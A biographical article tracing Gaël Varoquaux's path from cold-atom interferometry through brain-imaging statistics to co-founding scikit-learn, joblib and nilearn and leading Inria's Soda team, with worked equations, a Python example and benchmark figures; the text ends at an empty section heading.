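# Gaël Varoquaux: from quantum physics to scikit-learn, Inria and Probabl

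## From cold-atom physics to brain imaging

Gaël Varoquaux is a French researcher in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples to make predictions. He is a research director at Inria, France's national research institute for computer science and applied mathematics, and he helped found scikit-learn, one of the most widely used machine-learning libraries. He trained as a quantum physicist and came to computing through the software he needed for his experiments. He then worked on brain images for about a decade before turning to health and social data.

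Scikit-learn is open-source software, with a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the code. Varoquaux has done most of this work as a permanent researcher at Inria, a state body whose permanent researchers are civil servants. Academia Europaea's *Gael Varoquaux*, a curriculum vitae, lists him as *chargé de recherche*, the usual entry rank for permanent researchers, from 2011 to 2019, and as research director (*directeur de recherche*), the senior rank, since 2019.

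### Cold atoms on an aeroplane

Varoquaux studied at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris from 2001 to 2004 and left with a master's degree in quantum physics. According to his *About me*, he did his doctorate from 2005 to 2007 at Université Paris-Sud in Orsay, under Alain Aspect, who later shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics. His papers from those years give a different address, the Laboratoire Charles Fabry of the Institut d'Optique, but the laboratory also belonged to Paris-Sud and to the national research agency CNRS.

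His subject was atomic sources for inertial sensors, which measure acceleration or rotation. In an atom interferometer, the accelerating object is a cloud of atoms that lasers have cooled until it barely spreads. The cloud falls freely in a vacuum chamber while three laser pulses strike it at equal intervals. The first pulse puts each atom into a superposition of two paths, the second turns the paths back towards each other, and the third recombines them. The share of atoms that ends up in each of two internal states depends on the phase difference between the paths. In *I.C.E*, Varoquaux, Zahzam and colleagues (2007) compared the process to reading the position of the falling atoms on an "optical ruler" made of laser light.

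The longer the atoms fall between pulses, the more precise the measurement, but on the ground they soon drop out of the beams. The ICE project (*Interférométrie Cohérente pour l'Espace*, coherent interferometry for space) therefore flew the experiment in an Airbus. The pilots fly parabolas, and for about 20 seconds at a time the aircraft and everything in it fall together.

A laboratory version of such an experiment weighs at least a tonne and needs a carefully controlled room. The ICE team replaced the usual lasers, which need regular realignment, with fibre components from the telecommunications industry. They doubled the frequency of the light to reach the 780 nanometres that rubidium absorbs. They drove the apparatus 500 km by truck from Palaiseau to Bordeaux, and it stayed aligned even though the temperature swung between 6 and 20 °C every day. During the flights, an amplifier lost 90%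 of its power, but the atom trap kept working. This first campaign tested only the source of cold atoms, without the interferometer pulses.

*Light-pulse atom interferometry in microgravity* (2009), which Varoquaux co-authored with Stern, Battelier and colleagues, reported interference fringes in flight with pulses 75 milliseconds apart, compared with about 20 milliseconds for the same apparatus on the ground. The team could not yet measure acceleration, because the aircraft's vibration ruled out the laser arrangement that makes the instrument sensitive to motion. That measurement came after Varoquaux had left the project. According to the review *Quantum Physics in Space* (2021), the ICE team reported the first airborne operation of a high-resolution cold-atom inertial sensor in 2011, and later made the first test of the equivalence principle with quantum sensors in a free-falling vehicle.

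### Potassium against rubidium

Varoquaux had helped plan a test of that kind. It concerned the universality of free fall, the part of the equivalence principle under which all bodies fall alike whatever their composition. Physicists express a violation as the Eötvös ratio η, the difference between two bodies' accelerations divided by their average. In *I.C.E*, Nyman, Varoquaux and colleagues had already designed the sensor around two species, rubidium and potassium. In *How to estimate the differential acceleration in a two-species atom interferometer*, Varoquaux, Nyman and colleagues (2009) worked out how to compare the fall of rubidium 87 with that of potassium 39, an atom less than half as heavy. By the time they submitted the paper, Varoquaux had a new address at a brain-imaging laboratory.

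For one species, the phase that the interferometer accumulates is

φ = k a T²

where a is the acceleration of the atoms relative to the mirror that reflects the lasers, T is the time between pulses, and k is the effective wavevector of the light, 4π divided by its wavelength. The experimenters cannot read φ directly. They count atoms, and the count follows A + B cos(φ + Φ), with Φ standing for noise.

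Most of that noise comes from the mirror, which shakes with the aircraft. If the mirror moves by one micrometre, the potassium phase changes by about 16 radians, more than two and a half periods of the cosine. A single count could then correspond to almost any acceleration. Averaging does not help, because the aircraft's own acceleration differs from one measurement to the next.

A second species helps because both clouds fall in front of the same mirror. Varoquaux and his co-authors proposed making the rubidium interval about 0.8% longer than the potassium one, so that kT² is equal for both. A real difference in acceleration, δa, then produces a constant phase difference δφ = kT² δa, while the vibration almost cancels. Because the two lasers have slightly different wavelengths (767 and 780 nanometres), a fraction of about 0.0085 of the vibration remains, which brings the 16 radians down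 to 0.14.

To extract δφ they used Bayesian estimation, which gives every candidate value a probability and revises it with each new measurement. Suppose one plots each pair of counts as a point, potassium against rubidium. The points scatter around an ellipse whose shape depends on δφ. Vibration common to the two species pushes the points along the ellipse and leaves its shape alone, so even a badly shaken measurement is informative. For each candidate δφ, Varoquaux and colleagues simulated the noise to find how probable an observed pair would be, turned this round with Bayes' theorem, and multiplied the results:

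p(δφ | all pairs) ∝ p(δφ | pair 1) × p(δφ | pair 2) × …

With mirror movements of up to a few micrometres, the estimate reached a precise value after fewer than ten pairs. But when δφ is close to zero, the value Einstein's theory predicts, the ellipse collapses into a line and the pairs no longer determine δφ. Adding a known phase jump of π/2 to one of the two interferometers solves this problem.

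For a mirror movement of about one micrometre, the paper gives an uncertainty of 0.03 radians after 30 measurements. With k = 4π/767 nm, or 1.64 × 10⁷ per metre, and T = 2 seconds, kT² is 6.6 × 10⁷. Dividing 0.03 by this gives an uncertainty of 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s² in the difference of accelerations, or about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of gravitational acceleration. This matches the paper's final figure for η but not its intermediate value of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s², which looks like a mistake.

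The figure of 0.03 may be optimistic. The paper's table of simulated errors gives an uncertainty of 0.037 radians for movements of half a micrometre and 0.101 radians for one and a half micrometres, which would put η between 6 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. All these figures come from simulations. The flights would not have beaten the limit of 10⁻¹³ that physicists had already reached with lunar laser ranging and torsion balances. But those tests used large objects, and the appeal of the flights was that they would test matter that only quantum mechanics describes.

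### Mayavi and the summer of 2008

After his doctorate, Varoquaux held a Marie Curie fellowship in 2007–2008 with Massimo Inguscio at LENS, a spectroscopy laboratory in Florence. It was his last post in physics. Université Paris-Saclay's profile *Gaël Varoquaux* (2023) attributes his change of field to the software problems he had during his thesis, and his own account is similar.

Around 2007, Varoquaux was designing magnetic coils for trapping atoms and wanted to see their fields in three dimensions. In *The Mayavi Python software, and my personal history*, he tells how he found Mayavi, an open-source program that Prabhu Ramachandran, a fluid dynamics researcher at IIT Bombay, had started around 2000. Mayavi lets people use VTK, a powerful C++ graphics library, from Python, a much easier language. Varoquaux began as a user. A conversation with Fernando Perez, the author of the interactive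 Python shell IPython, gave him the confidence to contribute, though he remembers being very intimidated by his first call with Ramachandran. He worked on "mlab", a set of simple plotting functions meant to feel natural to Matlab users, then on bugs, documentation and examples.

In February 2008 the project won a FOSS India Award, a prize for free and open-source software. Sahay (2008), in *And the winners for FOSS India Awards are*, listed MayaVi and its companion package TVTK as separate winners, each receiving 25,000 rupees. The announcement includes only project names, but Varoquaux records the award as shared with Ramachandran.

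He spent most of that summer in Austin, Texas, at Enthought, a company at the centre of scientific computing in Python. He worked on data processing and visualisation, mostly for the oil industry according to Academia Europaea, and his salary paid for two trips to California. Varoquaux (2008), in *My travels this summer*, describes a summer school on the mathematics of brain imaging at UCLA, where he noticed how much the field depended on software and how little its groups did to avoid duplicating each other's work. He then went to the SciPy conference and on to Berkeley, to the team behind nipy (NeuroImaging in Python), where he wrote that he had stayed "just long-enough to understand the problems, and not to solve them". His CV lists Berkeley as a software engineering post, but the blog post suggests he spent about a week there, trying to display brain data with Mayavi.

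In the same post he warned that starting a career in a new academic field would leave him little time for open source, but two years later he was working on scikit-learn.

### Brain imaging at NeuroSpin

Varoquaux began his new career in 2008 as a postdoc in Parietal, an Inria team working on statistics and machine learning for brain imaging. The team was based at NeuroSpin, the brain-imaging centre of the French atomic energy commission (CEA) at Saclay. Bertrand Thirion became his most regular co-author there.

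The data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygenation. A scanner typically records the whole brain every two or three seconds, in cubes about three millimetres wide. Varoquaux first studied the resting state, the brain activity of people who lie in the scanner with no task. Even then, activity in distant regions rises and falls together, a pattern neuroscientists call functional connectivity. Because patients don't have to do anything, doctors could in principle record it in people too ill to take a test.

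The statistical trouble is a shortage of data. Varoquaux, Gramfort and colleagues (2010), in *Brain covariance selection*, scanned 20 healthy people twice and divided each brain into 137 regions, which makes 9,316 pairs. Each session gave them 244 images. A direct estimate of all the connections from so few images mostly fits noise. They therefore assumed that everyone has the same wiring diagram, with connections of different strength. In mathematical terms, they estimated for each person s a matrix K⁽ˢ⁾ in which a zero at position (i, j) means that regions i and j have no direct link once one accounts for all the others, and they added the penalty

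λ Σ √( Σₛ (Kᵢⱼ⁽ˢ⁾)² ), with the outer sum over all pairs i ≠ j

which sets a connection to zero either in everyone or in nobody.

They tested the model by cross-validation, fitting it on one of a person's two sessions and measuring how probable it made the other, held-out session. The shared-wiring model scored 45.6 on average, on a logarithmic scale. The best model that used only the person's own data scored 43.0, the best single model for the whole group 41.8, and the direct estimate −57.1. The shared-wiring model was also much simpler than the best individual model, with about 700 connections rather than nearly half of all possible ones. They believed it was the first cross-validated model of spontaneous brain activity.

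They were interested in stroke as a medical use. As a postdoc in 2010–2011 at INSERM, the French health research institute, Varoquaux worked on predicting the mental deficits that a stroke leaves. In *Detection of brain functional-connectivity difference in post-stroke patients* (2010), Varoquaux, Baronnet and colleagues compared each of 10 patients with 20 healthy people of similar age, over 33 brain regions.

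One cannot simply subtract one correlation matrix from another, because the result is in general no longer a valid correlation matrix. They first rescaled each person's matrix by the group average, Σ*, so that a person exactly like the average would give the identity matrix I:

dΣ = Σ*^(−½) Σ Σ*^(−½) − I

Under the model, the entries of dΣ are statistically independent, so one can test each connection separately. These tests found more differences than the usual subtraction. One patient with damage to the right visual cortex had stronger connections in the left visual cortex, a sign that the brain had reorganised itself beyond the lesion. The method found no differences in some patients with small lesions. It is only a step towards prognosis, since the paper has no data on how the patients later recovered.

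Inria gave Varoquaux a permanent post in 2011, and over the following years his research continued alongside the development of scikit-learn and nilearn, its offshoot for brain images. In 2013 he received an honourable mention for the François Erbsmann Prize, which his CV calls the most prestigious award in medical imaging. *Dr. Hervé Lombaert wins the Francois Erbsmann Prize for the best paper* (2013), from McGill's School of Computer Science, describes the prize as going to the best paper by a young scientist giving a first talk at the IPMI conference. Lombaert won it that year. Varoquaux's mention was presumably for his paper at the meeting, *Cohort-Level Brain Mapping* (Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013).

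The IPMI paper, which was about finding specialised regions of the brain, grew into a larger project on decoding mental processes from brain images. In the usual experiment, people do a task, such as looking at faces, and researchers see which brain regions respond. Inferring the task from the response is much less reliable. The intraparietal sulcus, for instance, responds in experiments on spatial attention, arithmetic and language, so its activity alone is weak evidence of what a person is doing. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) pooled 30 studies with 837 subjects, 196 experimental conditions and almost 7,000 brain maps, and labelled the conditions with a common vocabulary.

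Their decoder has two layers. The first consists of many simple classifiers, some of which distinguish between closely related terms such as faces and places. The second combines their outputs to determine whether each term applies. They tested the decoder a hundred times, each time holding out three entire studies, so that it had to recognise mental processes in experiments it had not been trained on. It succeeded, but its vocabulary was only about twenty terms, such as "faces", "digits", "left hand" and "language", because a term had to occur in several studies to be useful. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* (Menuet, Meudec and colleagues, including Varoquaux and Thirion, 2022) later extended the approach to tens of thousands of images from a public repository.

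### Cross-validation with small samples

All of this work relies on cross-validation, and *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) examines how reliable it is with the amounts of data usual in brain imaging. A classifier that separates patients from healthy people might be right for 70 out of 100 test subjects. Even if its true accuracy is exactly 70%, its score will vary by chance between samples of 100 people, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. About 95% of scores will fall within roughly 9 points of the true accuracy, so a score of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 61% to 79%.

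Varoquaux used a slightly narrower range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and a true accuracy of 75%. The ideal calculation then gives an error of ±7 points for 100 observations. The errors were larger in practice. He and colleagues had compared cross-validated scores on real brain data with scores on large held-out sets, and found errors of at least 10 points either way. He found similar errors with simulated data, where he could check the true accuracy on 10,000 fresh samples. With brain data, errors are larger than for coin tosses because observations from the same person or session resemble each other, and because the classifier changes with its training data. As a rule of thumb, he gives ±15 points for 30 observations, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000. The median number of observations across 642 published studies he collected was 89.

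Errors of this size matter more because researchers choose among many ways to analyse the same data, and can pick one that scored well by chance. To show this, Varoquaux took a well-known dataset in which a person looks at faces and places, and swapped the labels in every other session, so that no method could truly do better than 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, the scores stayed between 44% and 52%. With six sessions the best variant reached 57%, and with four it reached 71%, which could pass for a real finding if a researcher published only that result.

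He suspected that the literature contains results of this kind because reported accuracy often falls as studies get larger, when it should rise if more data makes better models. Large studies mix hospitals, scanners and types of patient, which makes prediction harder and could explain the fall. As evidence against this explanation, he cited autism research to which he had contributed, in which pooling data from several sites improved prediction.

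Varoquaux thought that better cross-validation could not solve the problem because the data do not contain the necessary information. He recommended larger samples, shared data, and testing any new method on several datasets before trusting it. He admitted that he had not always done this himself, citing a 2012 algorithm he co-authored, whose benefits he and his colleagues could not reproduce on other data.

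## Scikit-learn, joblib and nilearn

In 2008 and 2009 Varoquaux and his brain-imaging colleagues were writing their own versions of basic machine-learning tools in the lab, which felt like a waste of time. They looked at existing libraries, but none convinced him, sometimes because of the licence and sometimes because of how they had to be used. They decided to make a new one but hated starting from scratch, so they took over an existing project. Varoquaux told this story on the Super Data Science Podcast, in *scikit-learn's Past, Present and Future, with scikit-learn co-founder Dr. Gaël Varoquaux* (2023).

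### Who founded scikit-learn

David Cournapeau started scikit-learn in 2007 with a grant from Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to write open-source software. Matthieu Brucher joined later that year and worked on it as part of his thesis. According to scikit-learn's *About us*, Fabian Pedregosa, Varoquaux, Alexandre Gramfort and Vincent Michel, all of Inria, took over the leadership in 2010 and made the first public release on 1 February. An early version of the history on the project's website names only Pedregosa as the new leader. He had joined in January 2010, the month before the release, according to the contributor list in an early edition of *About us*. Inria paid him to work on the library full time from 2010 to 2012.

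Varoquaux traces scikit-learn back to around 2005, when some machine-learning code began to grow inside SciPy, Python's library of numerical routines. The code was not mature enough to stay there, so it moved into a "scikit", an add-on package for SciPy. The Inria team took over this package and eventually replaced all of its code. Varoquaux considered the code less important than the community of developers the team gained from the start by building on a SciPy offshoot.

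The two accounts are compatible, because Cournapeau founded the project and the Inria group wrote and released the library known today. Varoquaux is a co-founder in the second sense, and the record of code changes supports that title. For one release in 2010, scikit-learn's *whats new* lists 262 commits (saved changes) by Pedregosa, 240 by Varoquaux, 149 by Gramfort, 116 by Olivier Grisel and 40 by Michel. The same release dropped the neural-network module, which dated from 2008. Commits are a rough measure, since a single commit may correct a spelling mistake or add an algorithm, and the shares varied a lot. For a release the following year, scikit-learn lists 85 commits by Pedregosa and only 12 by Varoquaux.

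### Fit, predict and transform

The team first built a new link between Python and LIBSVM, a C++ library for support vector machines, which classify data by finding the boundary that best separates two groups. They did this because the existing link made too many copies of the data in memory. Next they needed good linear models and a way to compare models by cross-validation. Their first interface felt wrong for this, so they changed it. The new interface became scikit-learn's best-known feature, and *API design for machine learning software* (Buitinck, Louppe and colleagues, 2013) explained the reasoning behind it.

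The data are an ordinary table of numbers, X, with a row for each sample (a patient, say) and a column for each feature (age, weight). Any values to predict go in a separate list, y. An estimator is an object with a `fit` method, which learns from the data. Many also have `predict`, which gives answers for new rows. Others have `transform`, which turns one table into another, for example by rescaling its columns. Creating an estimator only stores its settings, and it learns nothing until the user calls `fit`. Since all estimators work this way, a user can replace a logistic regression with a random forest by changing one name.

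The designers kept the learning algorithm and the model it produces in one object. They thought that separate objects would confuse beginners and give the developers twice as many classes to maintain, although separating them would have made it easier to send a finished model to another computer without the rest of the library.

Suppose a hospital has a table of 100 patients and wants to predict which of them will come back within a month. It first sets aside 20 patients for a final test. Logistic regression usually works better if all columns have similar ranges, so the first step is to rescale each column:

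z = (x − m) / s

where m is the column's mean and s its standard deviation. If the training patients were 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 years old, m would be 50 and s about 14.1, and a test patient aged 80 would get z = 2.12. If one included that patient when calculating m and s, they would become 55 and 17.1, and z would fall to 1.46. The training ages would shift too, so the model would have learned from data that depend on the test patient. This is known as leakage, and it can make a model look better than it is. Rescaling usually does little harm, but a step that picks out the most useful columns can do a lot.

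A pipeline prevents this by joining the scaler and the classifier into one estimator. When the user calls `fit`, the pipeline calculates m and s from the training rows, rescales those rows and trains the classifier on them. When the user calls `predict`, it applies the stored m and s to the new rows.

Logistic regression also has a setting, C, that controls how closely the model follows the training data. To choose it, one can use a grid search, which tries every value on a list. The whole program is short:

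```python
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
from sklearn.model_selection import GridSearchCV, train_test_split
from sklearn.pipeline import make_pipeline
from sklearn.preprocessing import StandardScaler

X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y, test_size=20)
model = make_pipeline(StandardScaler(), LogisticRegression())
search = GridSearchCV(model, {"logisticregression__C": [0.1, 1, 10]}, cv=5)
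search.fit(X_train, y_train)
search.score(X_test, y_test)
```

The search divides the 80 training patients into five groups of 16. For each value of C, it trains the pipeline on four groups and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on every group. Three values of C require 15 rounds of training, and each round calculates m and s from only its own 64 training patients. The search then picks the value with the best average score and trains once more on all 80 patients. Only the last line of the program uses the 20 test patients. With so few, the result would still be imprecise.

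The example leaves every other setting at its default. Buitinck and colleagues wrote that they chose defaults to suit many common situations. But ten years later, Varoquaux said on the podcast that the real requirement was that a model should run without an error, and that a default number of clusters, for instance, is "meaningless". He thought that none of the defaults was badly wrong, but that the team had made some poor choices it could no longer easily correct, because a change might break other people's programs.

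The interface also spread beyond the library. Scikit-learn accepts any object that has the right methods, so other developers can write tools that fit into its pipelines and grid searches. In 2026 Varoquaux described the interface as a standard.

### The speed test of 2011

In *Scikit-learn* (2011), Pedregosa, Varoquaux and colleagues compared scikit-learn with five other libraries usable from Python. They timed six methods on a dataset of 4,400 rows and 500 columns, though not every library had all six.

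| Method | scikit-learn | Fastest rival | Slowest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 5.2 s | 5.63 s (Shogun) | 40.48 s (MDP) |
| Lasso, a linear model that ignores most columns | 1.17 s | 37.35 s (PyMVPA) | 105.3 s (mlpy) |
| Elastic net, a variant of the lasso | 0.52 s | 1.44 s (PyMVPA) | 73.7 s (mlpy) |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.57 s | 0.56 s (PyMVPA) | 1.41 s (mlpy) |
| Principal components, which condense many columns into a few | 0.18 s | 0.33 s (Shogun) | 8.93 s (PyMVPA) |
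| k-means, which sorts rows into clusters | 1.34 s | 0.68 s (Shogun) | over an hour (PyBrain) |

Scikit-learn came first in four of the six tests and missed first place in nearest neighbours by a hundredth of a second. In k-means it was clearly slower than Shogun and mlpy (0.79 seconds). Its k-means was written in pure Python, and the array operations had to pass over the data several times. For support vector machines, all six libraries ran the same LIBSVM code, so the differences came from the code each had built around it. The scikit-learn team had avoided memory copies and also modified LIBSVM.

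These timings are fifteen years old, and the team chose the dataset and methods. They do show that the team was trying to write most of the library in an easy language without making it slow.

Shogun and mlpy both used the GPL licence, which requires anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code to share that program's source code on the same terms. Scikit-learn has a BSD licence, which lets companies use its code in closed-source products. Because of this choice, the developers could not borrow code from GPL software such as the GNU Scientific Library.

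### The contributors

Varoquaux knew Olivier Grisel from the Python community in Paris. Grisel worked at a startup and was interested in machine learning, and the two began working together almost immediately. A few years later Grisel joined the Inria team as an engineer.

The team sought out Peter Prettenhofer, an expert in gradient boosting. This method adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Prettenhofer agreed to merge his work with theirs and joined in October 2010. His first large contribution was stochastic gradient descent, a way of training a model on a few rows at a time.

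Other contributors came uninvited, and Varoquaux recalled that he knew nothing about random forests, which average many decision trees, until an expert turned up and contributed them. The podcast transcript calls the expert "Jean-Luc", but it was probably Gilles Louppe of the University of Liège. Pedregosa (2012) announced decision trees and ensemble methods, which combine several models, in the January 2012 release. In scikit-learn's list of commits from around that time, Andreas Müller is first with 246, followed by Grisel with 242, Louppe with 220 and Brian Holt with 183. None of these four belonged to the group that had taken over in 2010. Varoquaux had 166 commits, Prettenhofer 65 and Pedregosa 64.

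People from other fields also changed the design. Those who worked with text had huge tables filled almost entirely with zeros, because any one document uses few of the possible words. They needed sparse matrices, which store only the nonzero entries, and Mathieu Blondel did much of the work of supporting them. Varoquaux said that the cultural differences were sometimes hard to overcome, but that the code became better and more general.

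In *Getting a big scientific prize for open-source software* (2019), Varoquaux wrote that the Inria group deliberately gave decision-making power to outsiders, some of whom they had never met, and did not use the library to promote their own research papers. By 2013 every major change needed approval from at least two developers who had not worked on it.

Scikit-learn now lists 19 maintainers, including Grisel, Müller and Loïc Estève. Varoquaux and Gramfort are still maintainers, while Pedregosa, Michel, Cournapeau and Brucher have moved to the emeritus list. Volunteers offer more code than the maintainers can check. Varoquaux said in 2023 that AI coding assistants were making this worse, because code that looks right had become easy to write but was still hard to review. The project had recently set up a documentation team so that people who explain things well could approve changes without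 being expert programmers.

He also wanted the library to grow more slowly, because he thought projects that grow too much collapse. He saw no point in competing with the deep-learning libraries. He had found Theano, one of the first, too complicated and did not much like Google's TensorFlow, but he loved PyTorch and was happy to leave neural networks to it.

### Joblib

Scikit-learn relies on joblib, a smaller library. Varoquaux started it soon after he moved into brain imaging, out of irritation with the programs he found there. A single calculation could take ten minutes, so researchers saved each intermediate result to a file. When they wanted to repeat only part of an analysis, they disabled the other steps by hand.

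In *Tracking objects in scientific code*, Varoquaux (2008) complained that this filled scientific programs with file names. To try several values of a parameter, he had to change code all over the program so that the results did not overwrite one another. Once a file was on the disk, he could not tell how he had made it. The simple solutions he had tried had all failed.

A later note at the end of the post says that its ideas went into joblib. But ecosyste.ms, which collects data on software packages, dates joblib's first release to 26 October 2008, two months before the post, so Varoquaux had already begun and was probably still looking for the right design. An early description of joblib mentions a "virtual lab-book" that would record what a scientist had run and the results.

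The main tool in joblib saves the results of functions to disk. When the program calls a function that the user has marked for saving, joblib computes a short code, called a hash, from the inputs and checks for a result saved under that hash. If there is one and the function's code hasn't changed, joblib loads it. Otherwise it runs the function and saves the result. The user doesn't have to change the rest of the program or invent file names for the results.

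Joblib, the second tool, runs loops in parallel. The 15 rounds of training in the hospital example do not depend on one another, so scikit-learn can use joblib to run several at once on a computer with several processor cores. If each process needed its own copy of a large table, memory would soon run out. According to Joblib's *Release Notes*, Grisel dealt with this in 2013 by letting the processes read large arrays from a shared file.

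Varoquaux wrote most of the early changes in those notes and Grisel most of the later ones. Varoquaux made 397 of the roughly 1,400 commits listed in ecosyste.ms, Grisel 339 and Estève 231.

### Nilearn

Scikit-learn expects a two-dimensional table, but an fMRI recording has four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Nilearn converts brain images into such tables. *Machine Learning for Neuroimaging with Scikit-Learn* (2014) explained the method while nilearn was still in development. Alexandre Abraham, Pedregosa, Michael Eickenberg, Philippe Gervais, Gramfort, Bertrand Thirion and Varoquaux, all of the Parietal team, wrote the paper with Andreas Müller and Jean Kossaifi.

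The researcher first applies a mask, a three-dimensional map that marks which of the scanner's cubes, called voxels, lie inside the brain. Voxels outside the brain contain only noise, so the researcher discards them. The remaining voxels' values at each successive moment form a row of the table. The researcher also cleans each voxel's signal, for example by removing the scanner's slow drift. The table no longer records which voxels are neighbours, but the researcher can use the mask to put results back in their places and draw them as a map of the brain.

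For example, Abraham and colleagues classified scans of one person looking at faces or houses. The data formed a table of about 1,400 rows and 40,000 columns. With far more columns than rows, a classifier can easily find patterns that are only chance, so they kept the 500 voxels whose activity differed most between the categories and trained a support vector machine on them. The classifier took five lines of code. The voxels that influenced it most lay in areas that earlier researchers had linked to seeing houses.

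The selection uses the labels, so choosing the 500 voxels from all the data before cross-validating would cause leakage and make the score too high. With the selection step inside it, a pipeline repeats the selection in each round, using only that round's training rows.

### Users and prizes

The number of people who have contributed code to scikit-learn grew from 183 in 2013 to 1,500 in 2019 and 2,200 in 2022. The number of users is much less certain. The podcast's host, Jon Krohn, gave a figure of 1.4 million downloads a day in December 2023. Varoquaux replied that an unknown share came from automated systems, such as servers that reinstall the library every time they test a program. But the count leaves out people who get scikit-learn as part of a larger software package. He guessed that it had several million users, perhaps tens of millions.

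In *An Open Source Software Award for scikit-learn* (2022), Goupil gave a much lower figure of more than 500,000 users a month, without explaining the count. Joblib had about 106 million downloads a month in 2025, but installing scikit-learn also downloads joblib, so this is no better as a count of people. In *Stepping up as probabl's CSO to supercharge scikit-learn and its ecosystem* (2026), Varoquaux called scikit-learn the most used machine-learning package and wrote that its downloads were still rising.

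Official recognition in France came late. Varoquaux complained that the country's AI report omitted scikit-learn but cited TensorFlow and Theano, the latter already abandoned by its developers. Then in November 2019, the Académie des Sciences and Inria gave their transfer prize, for research that finds uses outside the laboratory, to Estève, Gramfort, Grisel, Thirion and Varoquaux.

Varoquaux was delighted with the prize, but wrote that five people on a stage did not fairly represent how the project had grown. Only permanent Inria staff could receive it, which excluded Cournapeau and almost all of the 1,500 contributors. Pedregosa was not among the winners either. Varoquaux remembered the first international sprint, in 2011, when people he had never met sat down next to him and worked hard on the same problems.

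In February 2022 the French research ministry gave scikit-learn one of its first ten open-science prizes for research software, in the community category. The announcement on Twitter mentioned Varoquaux, but he wrote to the project's mailing list that the prize was for the software and the whole community, "and not an individual" (quoted in Nothman, 2022, *Scikit-learn got a prize in France*). He added that, as far as he knew, the prize came with no money.

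## The Soda team and machine learning on tables

While scikit-learn was growing, Varoquaux's research moved slowly away from brain imaging. In his yearly report posts, he gave brain imaging as the theme of his best work of 2017. For 2018 he mentioned DirtyData, a project on badly formatted data, and for 2019 he named computational statistics as the common theme. He spent 2019–2020 as an invited professor in Montréal, where, according to Academia Europaea, he worked on brain imaging and mental health in McGill University's neurosurgery department and on machine learning at Mila, the city's AI institute.

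One reason for the change was disappointment with medical imaging. Varoquaux and Veronika Cheplygina reviewed the field and found that larger datasets had not made predictions more accurate, and that the error in measuring a method's accuracy was often larger than the reported improvement. They also blamed the pressure to publish. In *2022 a new scientific adventure machine learning for health and social sciences* (Varoquaux, 2023), he wrote that he still believed machine learning could improve patients' health, but that the review had probably pushed him towards evaluating models and using richer sources of data. Most machine-learning researchers work on images, language and sound. Data about people usually come as tables, with gaps, dates and repeated measurements, and he thought researchers had neglected them.

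In 2022 he set up an Inria team, Soda, as a spin-off from Parietal. The name stands for "social data", though he admitted he mainly found it fun. Within a year it had about 25 people, including the Inria engineers who work on scikit-learn. The four permanent researchers were Varoquaux, Marine Le Morvan, Judith Abécassis and Jill-Jênn Vie, who works on education. Inria's *SODA* places the team between machine learning, databases and the quantitative social sciences, such as epidemiology and empirical economics. The team wants models that learn from raw databases with little manual cleaning, and statistical methods that remain valid when values are missing or when the people in the data are not typical.

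### Biased data in health

Varoquaux illustrated that last problem with the Covid-19 pandemic, telling Université Paris-Saclay that figures for the prevalence of Covid depended on testing policy. He compared this to opinion polls, in which people hide some of their views. Suppose a city tests 1,000 people a day for Covid, all with obvious symptoms, and 300 are positive. It then doubles its testing to include milder cases, and 400 of 2,000 people are positive. Reported cases have risen by a third and the share of positive tests has fallen from 30% to 20%, but the epidemic has not changed. A model trained on either series would reflect the testing policy as well as the virus.

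The usual remedy in medicine is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. But trials often recruit people who differ from the patients doctors will later treat. In a 2022 study led by Bénédicte Colnet, Varoquaux and colleagues analysed a correction for this, which gives more weight to the kinds of people the trial recruited too rarely. For n participants, the corrected estimate of the treatment's effect is

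τ = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) × [ AᵢYᵢ/π − (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ/(1 − π) ]

where Yᵢ is the outcome for person i, Aᵢ is 1 for those who got the treatment and 0 for the others, and π is the probability of getting it. The weight w(x) is the share of people of type x in the target population divided by their share in the trial.

For example, suppose 80% of a trial's participants are under 65, but only half of the real patients are. The treatment prevents 10 deaths per 100 younger patients but only 2 per 100 older ones. The trial's plain average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 deaths prevented per 100 patients. Weighting younger participants by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and older ones by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 lowers the estimate to the correct value of 6.

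The correction also amplifies chance variation in the small group of older participants, because each of them now counts two and a half times. Colnet and colleagues derived exact formulas for the estimate's bias and variance at any sample size, when the characteristics are categories such as age groups. The error depends on the sizes of both the trial and the survey that describes the target population. They also found that the estimate improves when it uses the share of participants who actually got the treatment instead of the planned probability π, even though π is the true value.

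Their formulas also help researchers choose which characteristics to include. If a trial recruited too many men but the drug works equally well in both sexes, weighting by sex makes the estimate noisier without correcting anything. Weighting by a characteristic that changes the drug's effect, but is equally common in the trial and the population, doesn't make the estimate noisier. These results are mathematical, and the correction works only for recorded characteristics.

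Trials can be biased, and hospital records are more so, because nobody collected them to answer a particular medical question. Varoquaux and Cheplygina found that bias can enter at every step of medical-imaging research, from the choice of data to the choice of statistics. If no source is free of bias, developers of medical AI have to measure and correct the bias in the data they have.

A model's risk estimates can also be right on average but wrong for every patient. Suppose it estimates a 30% risk of complications for each of 200 patients, and 60 of them have complications. The model is well calibrated, since 60 is 30% of 200, but 100 of those patients may have had a true risk of 10% and the other 100 a true risk of 50%. Statisticians call this error the grouping loss. In a study led by Alexandre Perez-Lebel, the team proposed what Varoquaux described as the first way to estimate it in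 standard settings. They found this error in modern image and language networks, especially when the new data differed from the training data, as they would at a new hospital.

### Trees against neural networks

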